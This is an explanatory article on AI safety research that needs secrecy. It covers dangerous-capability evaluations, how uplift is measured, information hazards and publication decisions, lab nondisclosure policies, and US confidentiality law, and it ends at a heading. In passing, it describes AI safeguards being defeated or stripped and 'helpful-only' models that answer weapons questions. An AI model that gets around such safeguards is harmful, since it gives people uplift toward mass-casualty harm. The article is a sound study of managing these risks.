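# AI safety research that requires secure or classified settings

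## What sensitive AI safety research is

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A small part of it handles material that would be dangerous if misused, such as exam questions about making a pathogen or a working way to break an encryption scheme. Researchers keep this material from the public, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the law requires it. Some of the work takes place in government buildings that admit only people with a security clearance, which means a government has investigated them and decided they may see its secrets.

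### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a computer program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. It acquires most of its abilities by training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Usage is loose, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a methods paper on experiments with people who use AI, lists "general-purpose AI", "foundation models" and "large language models" among the terms in the literature for much the same category.

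Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer, so many leading companies keep them on their own servers. Customers can send questions and receive answers, but they can't access the weights. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and alter these "open-weight" models.

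Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to screen questions and answers. A company that runs the model itself can also watch for suspicious customers and cut them off. All of these measures can fail. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, cites a competition that produced over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Safeguards are weaker still on models with open weights. The agenda describes them as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of risk after release as irreversible. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model has much the same freedom as someone who downloads an open one.

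### Dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some evaluations also cover manipulation, deception or a model's capacity to act without supervision. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. A more demanding kind gives the model a job, such as breaking into a practice network.

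These tests tend to underestimate the worst a model could do, because somebody with more time or a better prompt than the tester may provoke worse behaviour. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, and models no longer reliably score low. According to *Singapore Consensus 2026*, several developers had reported by July 2026 that their evaluations could not rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

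A benchmark score also leaves out the person at the keyboard. A model may know a great deal about a weapon and still add little to what a determined reader could find in a library. Researchers who want to measure the addition speak of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

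Suppose 100 people with no laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. All of them may use textbooks and the internet, and a randomly chosen half may also use the model. Without the model, 10 of 50 people succeed (20%). With it, 16 of 50 succeed (32%). The uplift is the difference, 12 percentage points.

The measured uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If the organisers had denied that group the internet, and only 2 of its 50 members (4%) had succeeded, the same model would have shown an uplift of 28 points rather than 12. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the advantage over the open documents, search engines and ordinary software that people already have. Sample size also matters. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the 12-point difference is about 9 points, so a 95% confidence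 interval runs from roughly −5 to +29, and the experiment cannot rule out that the model made no difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for inadequate samples and missing control groups.

Many studies report uplift as a ratio instead. In the example, the ratio is 32/20, or 1.6. A rise from 1% to 1.6% has the same ratio but means only six more successes per thousand people, compared with 120 in the example. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of past experiments, with ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, and a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices in another study. Readers need the starting rates to convert those figures into a number of extra successes.

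The term "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, Britain's AI institute has tied it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The definition matters because companies base decisions on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which sets its critical threshold at "material uplift", beyond what public research and tools offer, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon.

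### What makes a study sensitive

A study can be sensitive because of the measure it uses, the result it produces or the object it examines. These call for different precautions, though people often group them together as "dangerous research".

The questions, tasks and answer keys that researchers use to test a model can themselves be sensitive. To find out whether a model can supply the missing step in a weapon design, the examiner has to know that step, and the answer key has to contain it. For example, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told US agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models. (Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret and that only cleared people with a need for it may see.) Many testers also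 keep harmless questions private, but only because a model that has seen the answers in training will score too well.

A result is sensitive when it reveals a weakness or capability that others could exploit. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The test itself involved no secrets, since the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, where anyone could look for them. The danger comes from spreading the findings, which researchers call an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

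The subject of a result does not by itself determine whether it is sensitive. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks that the company's researchers found with a model, one on a digital signature scheme and one on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system then in operation. Both announcements concern AI and codebreaking, so a rule that sorted research by topic would have treated them alike.

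The object under study is either a model's weights or a model with its safeguards removed. When an ordinary model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, the refusal reveals very little about its knowledge of the subject. Some evaluators therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse. If a criminal stole a copy, it would answer their questions as readily as the evaluator's.

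The precautions depend on which part of the research is hazardous. If only the test questions are hazardous, a team can keep them secret and still publish the score, although readers must then trust that the questions are good. If the result is hazardous, the team must decide whom to tell, how much and when. If the hazard is an object, such as a model, the written report may be entirely harmless, and the effort goes into securing the computers that store the model. One project can involve all three hazards, as when a government laboratory puts secret questions to a helpful-only model and finds that it answers them well.

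### Who does the work

AI companies do a large share of sensitive AI safety research because they hold the model weights and can test a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. However, they mostly lack the government's secret information. A company cannot easily check whether its model has correctly answered a question about nuclear warhead design, and in most cases it cannot legally possess the information needed to check.

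National laboratories and defence and intelligence agencies hold that knowledge. The membership of a US taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), is fairly representative of them. NIST's November 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and secures government communications. The other members it names are the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

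Some governments have also founded institutes to study AI, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). It hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The remaining groups are independent evaluators, such as Apollo Research, which tests companies' models for deceptive behaviour. These evaluators are valuable because they did not build the models they judge, but they depend on others for access to frontier models and state secrets.

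The American counterpart of the British institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its changes of name make the literature harder to follow. Although the new name drops the word "safety", FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, judged that the institute's main role, evaluating models and acting as industry's point of contact in government, was more or less the same.

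On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The centre is therefore now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name Reuters used in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026). Older documents use the earlier names, so reports by the same office may refer to it as "AISI", "CAISI" or "CAISSI".

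NIST's page for its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's task as leading *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and coordinating with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The centre is small for that job. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. On the classified side, the June order gives the director of the NSA the authority to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", a government label for those whose cyber capabilities pass a set threshold.

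### The case for openness, and the exception

Most AI safety research needs no secrecy. Most of the agenda in *Singapore Consensus 2026* could be carried out at any university and published without giving anyone a dangerous capability. This includes keeping abusive images out of training data, measuring whether chatbots flatter users into harmful beliefs, making software agents reliable, and labelling AI-generated media. *Singapore Consensus 2026* also argues that rival companies and countries lose little by sharing certain kinds of safety work, much as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on safety information while competing for orders. But it lists secure infrastructure for outside scrutiny as a need in every area, because some of the most important scrutiny involves material that cannot be made public.

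For that remainder, openness and safety conflict. Holding back a weakness can give defenders time to respond. After their discovery, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own systems' switch to newer cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. How much time secrecy provides is uncertain because, as the companies note, laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and a rival could find the same flaw as soon as next month. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a finding. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a study without adequate transparency and sharing as effectively a black box whose other merits no external party can assess. Governments and companies may be relying on such studies to decide whether to release a model. Any assessment of secret safety research therefore has to consider both what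 the secrecy protects and what harm it does.

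## When a safety finding is itself dangerous to share

### What counts as an information hazard

The usual definition of an information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It covers any true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it, but excludes false information, however damaging. Bostrom's examples include a rival firm learning a trade secret, an embarrassing fact coming out, and a relative giving away the result of a football match.

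People who test whether AI models can help with weapons use the term "information hazard" more narrowly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists as examples detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, on how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known.

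An information hazard in the narrow sense harms strangers, through someone who misuses what they have read. One way to distinguish it from other sensitive information is to ask whom publication would hurt. Publishing a trade secret weakens a company against its competitors, while publishing an embarrassing finding damages the company's reputation but usually benefits the public. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years and so exposed many patients to heart risks. Leaking harmless test questions that testers keep private spoils the test but does little other damage.

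Companies may withhold a finding for both commercial and safety reasons. A method for improving a model's performance, for example, may be worth money to a competitor and useful to a criminal. The standard from McCaslin and colleagues does not ask companies to publish proprietary or dangerous methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the record of a workshop, adds legal liability as a motive. Without some protection from it, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand a risk. An outsider who sees only a gap in a report can't tell which motive produced it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists commercial confidentiality and information hazards as separate constraints on openness. They deserve separate treatment because the public has a far stronger claim to a company's embarrassing safety data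 than to instructions for making nerve gas.

### What an attacker could learn from each part of a study

Suppose a team tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The team could publish its questions, its answer key, the method it used to get the model's best performance, the score, or only the fact that it found a weakness.

The answer key is usually the most dangerous of these to leak, because an attacker who has the correct answers no longer needs the model. Bostrom calls specific dangerous information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a data hazard. McCaslin and colleagues show how a company might still publish a sample question. In their invented example, the company removes the name of the pathogen, the modification and about 600 words of laboratory procedure, but states how hard the question was compared with the rest of the test.

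Questions without answers reveal less, but they still show where experts think the difficulties lie. Someone planning an attack has many methods to choose from and may waste years on bad ones. Bostrom calls anything that shortens this search an attention hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI companies, warns that reports on biological tests may therefore increase the risks the tests are meant to measure.

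Elicitation methods, which draw out a model's capabilities, are more dangerous the more access an attacker has to the model. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards will work on questions that the testers never asked. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the earlier edition of the 2026 agenda, singles out methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive to share. But readers need to know something about the elicitation to interpret a low score. A report can often say how many attempts the model had and what tools it used without printing the prompt.

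The score itself contains no biological knowledge. At most, an attacker could use a table comparing several models to choose one. Governments and customers also need the score more than any other part of the finding, and Song and colleagues argue that it may be in a company's or country's own interest to warn others that a new system poses a global risk of misuse.

The bare fact that a weakness exists can be anything from harmless to very valuable. Bostrom observes that merely showing that a nuclear bomb was possible gave other countries useful information, and he calls this kind of risk an idea hazard. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings, even without the methods, they told rivals that there was something to find. A practical demonstration may add to the danger that a theoretical argument has already created, so *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity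 Vulnerability*, advice for people who find holes in the screening of DNA orders, recommends taking as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard.

### The counterfactual test

How much an attacker gains also depends on what they could have found without the study. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests that information is high-risk only if it gives a significant capacity to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. Researchers make the same comparison when they measure a model's uplift.

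How dangerous a finding is to share depends on who reads it. A state weapons laboratory may have worked it out years ago, and a person with no laboratory experience can't use it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "Goldilocks zone" for readers between these extremes, who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Which readers fall in this zone depends on what is released. A scientific insight helps most when given to strong teams that came close to discovering it, computer code is more useful to weaker teams, and model weights are most useful to people who could not afford the training.

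Information that is already public can still be dangerous to point out, because "public" covers both front-page news and a footnote in a thesis that almost nobody has read. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme, which took only a hint about where to look and no secret information. Still, a common objection to secrecy is that the information is already public, and sometimes this is right. Secrecy then has drawbacks and no benefit, and it may even backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment can infer that the information is valuable.

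A related argument for publishing is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this argument entirely and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a good rule for people who might all follow it, because it stops each of them from using the others as an excuse to publish. It is less useful when the concern is a hostile intelligence service, which will not follow the rule. In that case the likely date of rediscovery matters, because it determines how much time secrecy can provide for repairs.

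### The compilation problem

The counterfactual test can fail if reviewers apply it to one fact at a time. Suppose a weapon requires five pieces of knowledge, each harmless alone. Publishing one more piece leaves three to find if only one was already public, but completes the set if four were. Lewis and colleagues conclude that a piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous. That piece may be a broadly useful laboratory technique, or the practical skill needed to make one work, so it may not look like a weapons secret.

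Piecing information together can be a contribution in itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in this way in the late 1970s and published it. At the time, probably only four governments knew the mechanism. The staff thought that nuclear secrecy was keeping policy in the hands of a small elite and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

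A set of test questions is also a compilation. An expert could write 200 questions entirely from open textbooks, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would pass every one. The set would still show which 200 facts, out of the millions in those textbooks, a specialist thought worth asking about. Reviewers therefore have to judge the whole set, together with whatever other teams have already published. They may also have to revisit that judgment, since Lewis and colleagues point out that a finding can become more hazardous when a technique it relies on becomes cheap.

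### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Publication informs defenders as well as attackers, so an assessment that counts only the attackers will always favour secrecy. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand it, and how much else they need before they can act on it. The same factors apply to defenders, along with whether more people will start looking for a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

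For software flaws, the answers to these questions favor publishing. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. So computer security researchers normally warn the vendor, wait for a patch and then publish.

Publishing a new way to make a virus more dangerous does little to help defenders. There may be no vaccine, as with HIV, and any vaccine that does exist must be given person by person. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe judged much AI research to be closer to these cases than to software, since misuse of AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on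 the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing would, on balance, reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

AI safety findings fall at different points on this scale. A prompt that defeats the safeguards of a model hosted on a company's own servers resembles a software flaw, because the company can block it for every user at once. The same kind of prompt is much harder to deal with for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies. If the prompt produced a working recipe for a pathogen, the recipe remains dangerous even after the model is fixed.

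Secrecy has also hurt defenders in biology. In 2013 researchers announced what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment. This also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually examined the organism, their results contradicted the original claims, including the one about antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues think wider disclosure might have done more good than harm in that case. They are more cautious about a 2001 experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, because the worst case was a vaccine-resistant smallpox.

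### A worked example

Suppose that there is a 1% chance, over some fixed period, of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. That comes to 100 expected deaths. A team has a finding that would help both sides. If the team publishes, new attackers add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the attack, which costs 10 expected deaths (0.001 × 10,000). Defenders also learn from the paper and cut the existing risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, which saves 10. The two effects cancel. In general:

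change in expected deaths = deaths per attack × (added risk − existing risk × share removed)

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected deaths added | Expected deaths prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Half the new attackers would have found it anyway (added risk 0.05 points) | 5 | 10 | Publish |
| Defenders remove a fifth of the existing risk | 10 | 20 | Publish |
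| The existing risk is 0.5% | 10 | 5 | Withhold |
| No defence exists | 10 | 0 | Withhold |
| The attack would kill 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |

The last row shows that a deadlier attack raises the stakes of the decision but doesn't change the answer, because the death toll multiplies both the harm and the benefit of disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise write that greater potential harm amplifies the consequences of disclosure in either direction. A weapon's deadliness alone therefore doesn't justify secrecy. The case for secrecy has to be that there are few good defences, or that attackers would not have discovered the attack on their own.

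Nobody knows these inputs to a tenth of a percentage point, and when the expected harm and benefit of publishing look equal, lopsided uncertainty can make one outweigh the other. If the added risk is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5 points, it averages 0.275 points, or 27.5 expected deaths against the 10 that publication prevents. Lewis and colleagues usually treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

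Restricted sharing may be better than both options. Suppose the team tells only vaccine developers. Leaks add 0.02 points of risk (2 deaths), but the developers remove 8% of the existing risk (8 deaths), so a net 6 deaths are prevented. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favoured a similar arrangement that would share general insights widely and reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

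### Two hard cases

Even a finding that a model failed can be dangerous to publish if it explains why. An attacker who reads that a model scored below the level of an untrained student on laboratory troubleshooting learns only that it is a poor assistant. Reporting that the model got step four wrong is also harmless, but adding which reagent it should have used reveals part of the correct procedure.

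A company can also reveal a result by not publishing it. If it reports every model that fails but none that pass, readers can infer fairly reliably that an unreported model passed. The company can avoid this by choosing the form of its report before it knows the result, so that readers get a score and a general conclusion either way.

It is harder to decide whether to publish a list of topics that the authors refused to test. The list contains no technical detail, but it might be the most useful page in the report for somebody choosing a weapon, because it shows what experts consider too dangerous even to ask about. Yet if the authors leave out the list without saying so, readers will think the test covered more than it did. Under the counterfactual test, a list that repeats the US government's public register of dangerous pathogens and toxins adds very little, whereas a ranking of that register,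 or an entry that is not on it, adds more. If the list does add more, the authors could say that they excluded some topics and roughly why, and show the list to an independent body. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for sensitive details generally, with the independent body adding a statement to the public report about what it saw.

### The least cautious holder

Often several people have the same finding, and any of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed that this leads to too many releases even if everyone means well, an effect they named the unilateralist's curse. Each person estimates the value of publishing and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Some will estimate too high and others too low, but the finding becomes public if even one person overestimates its value enough to publish.

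If *N* people hold a dangerous finding and each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly publishing it, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and colleagues consider a moderately harmful release, whose true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in the holders' estimates. A single holder then wrongly publishes about 16% of the time. The chance of a wrongful release rises to about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten.

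Because the least cautious holder of a dangerous finding will decide for everyone, Bostrom and colleagues conclude that holders should coordinate, which they could do by taking a majority vote or deferring to an existing institution. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. Holders who can't talk to each other, perhaps because talking would spread the secret, can still raise their own standards for publishing. Each should judge the case for publishing as if all the others had considered it and declined. In one version of the model with four holders, the best policy is to publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error in the estimate.

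Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical evidence for this advice is weak. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with security clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on that admission, arguing that acting alone has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that more defiance helped. The model also assumes independent errors. Researchers who trained in the same few laboratories probably make similar mistakes, in which case adding more of them raises the risk by less than the formula implies.

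The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one of several people can block a release. If four reviewers can each veto a finding whose publication would be moderately beneficial, and their judgment is as good as that of the holders above, they will wrongly suppress it about half the time.

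## Levels of secrecy, from voluntary withholding to classification

What a researcher may do with a dangerous finding depends on the kind of secrecy that covers it. Secrecy can rest only on the holder's own choice, on a contract or on criminal law. Any one holder of a voluntary secret can decide to make it public, but an official secret can legally remain secret even after a newspaper has printed it. Most of the relevant law is American because the companies and laboratories that do most of this work are in the United States.

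### Publishing some or all of a finding

Openness is the default in science. Authors decide whether to publish, and once they do, anyone may read the result and the decision cannot be reversed. In the United States, the First Amendment protects authors from most government attempts to stop publication.

Authors who consider part of a study dangerous can publish the rest. They usually make the cuts themselves, sometimes after a journal editor or outside expert objects to a passage. The law generally doesn't punish them for publishing the missing part later, so it stays secret until they release it or someone else works it out.

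A team can also share the sensitive part of its work only with vetted people. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins to evade the software that screens DNA orders. They lodged the hazardous data and code with a biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, which checks who applicants are and what they want the material for. Successful applicants sign a use agreement. Breaking the agreement could lead to loss of access and a claim for breach of contract, but would not normally be a crime. Governments also share selectively. According to CDO Magazine, Anthropic trained a filter for nuclear conversations on a list of risk indicators curated by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons.

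### Company confidentiality

Inside a company, managers decide what is confidential, and employees sign a non-disclosure agreement promising not to reveal it. Outside testers usually sign one too. An employee who breaks the agreement can lose their job and owe damages. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft benefits a foreign government.

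Trade secret protection has limits. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and federal law shields employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government in order to report a suspected crime. Information also stops being a trade secret once it becomes generally known. The company can sue whoever leaked it, but it can't undo the disclosure.

### Secrecy by choice

Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous work secret before any government asked them to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict AI, describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers on nuclear fission in early 1940. One of the papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The German programme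 might have gone differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, adopted a broader policy. It would keep most results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the usual practice, in which researchers normally publish a result unless they have a reason to withhold it. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explained the policy in its *2018 Update* (2018).

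Soares worried mainly that nobody could predict which ideas about safety would also help people build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a calculation and does nothing to make computers faster, so a similar discovery would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them might do harm, and it could take years to find out.

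He also thought secrecy would help people think. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't had time to consider, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to make public. Some of his reasons had little to do with danger. Writing up half-formed ideas took time, and he doubted that many outsiders benefited from them.

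MIRI expected secrecy to make it substantially harder to recruit, raise money, get feedback and work with outsiders. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) that MIRI's decision was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

The results of MIRI's nondisclosure policy were hard to interpret. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research that had most excited him had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not list secrecy as a possible cause, but outsiders could hardly judge whether it was one because they hadn't seen the work. At that point MIRI still kept most of its other research undisclosed by default, although it published a selection. According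 to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI turned towards policy and public communication in 2023 and made research a lower priority, so the nondisclosure policy had less to cover.

Conjecture, an AI company in London, wrote a more detailed set of rules, its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of very capable AI, such as a faster way to train a model. This includes Conjecture's interest in a technique someone else has already published, because revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique. Each project is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, while a private one is open to named groups, such as everybody at another laboratory.

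The policy justifies the lists with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is about 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

Anyone at Conjecture could ask to start a project as a secret, and the infohazard coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, had to justify any refusal. A private project could become public only if every member consented and trusted outsiders strongly supported it. This is close to a single-member veto, which suppresses too many useful findings. Staff signed non-disclosure agreements, and anyone who leaked intentionally, including a senior manager, would be dismissed. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, or his deputy would if Leahy was the suspect. Conjecture designed the rules mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against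 spies to other policies.

Four months later, Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that the policy bound all employees. Others had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Meanwhile, other developers kept releasing more capable models. A version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* was still on its website in 2025, and Leahy ran the company until 2026. The policy may have kept Conjecture's own ideas from spreading, but by the company's own account it had not started the shared practice among laboratories that Conjecture had also hoped for.

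### What AI companies say they withhold

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights, and all twelve include some form of accountability, but none of the nine common elements METR identifies is a rule about which findings to withhold. A company can therefore have a detailed policy on protecting its model and still decide case by case which research to publish. Anthropic has described roughly this approach, saying that it weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities and sends difficult cases to a formal review.

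System cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, are more specific. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, states that the company does not publish the results of its nuclear tests with the NNSA, and that the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it. OpenAI's card for its o1 model, from December 2024, states that its nuclear tests used no classified information, which limited what the company could assess. Anthropic withholds results from the public, whereas OpenAI could not have filled the gap with a fuller system card, because the government's secrets were out of its reach.

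California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, limits what large developers can withhold. It requires them to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can learn more about why a report has gaps, but they still have to trust the company's explanation.

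### Controlled unclassified information and export controls

Governments hold much information that is sensitive but not classified. The White House's executive order *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) replaced the different markings that US agencies had each created for such information. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows an agency to protect. The agency decides whether a document qualifies, and people with a lawful government purpose may read it without a security clearance. A breach can bring discipline, the loss of a contract or whatever penalty the underlying law provides. The control has no standard expiry date and lasts until the agency lifts it. AI companies and universities usually encounter CUI requirements as a condition of a government contract.

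Export controls restrict the transfer of technology, including technical information, to other countries and their citizens. The State Department controls military items, and the Commerce Department controls civilian items with military uses. Even showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in a California office can count as an export to that colleague's country. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

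The Commerce Department's export rules mostly don't apply to information that is already published. In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it exempted weights that anyone could download. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

It is unclear how far the government can use export controls to stop publication. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal district court held that the program's source code was speech, and an appeals panel later agreed. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Mark and Scher therefore regard the constitutional status of software as unsettled.

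The main protection for university science against restrictions of this kind is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. It states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research and product development. Under the directive, if the government needs to control the results of fundamental research it has funded, it should classify them rather than create a looser category of "sensitive" science that professors may do but not discuss.

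The directive makes an exception for statutory restrictions, so export-control law can still apply. It also covers only federally funded work. A university team that studies how models reveal dangerous information can rely on it if a federal grant pays for the study, but a team inside an AI company can't. The university team can also lose the protection by accepting a contract that gives a sponsor the right to approve its publications, because results that need approval no longer count as results that scientists ordinarily publish.

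### Confidential, Secret and Top Secret

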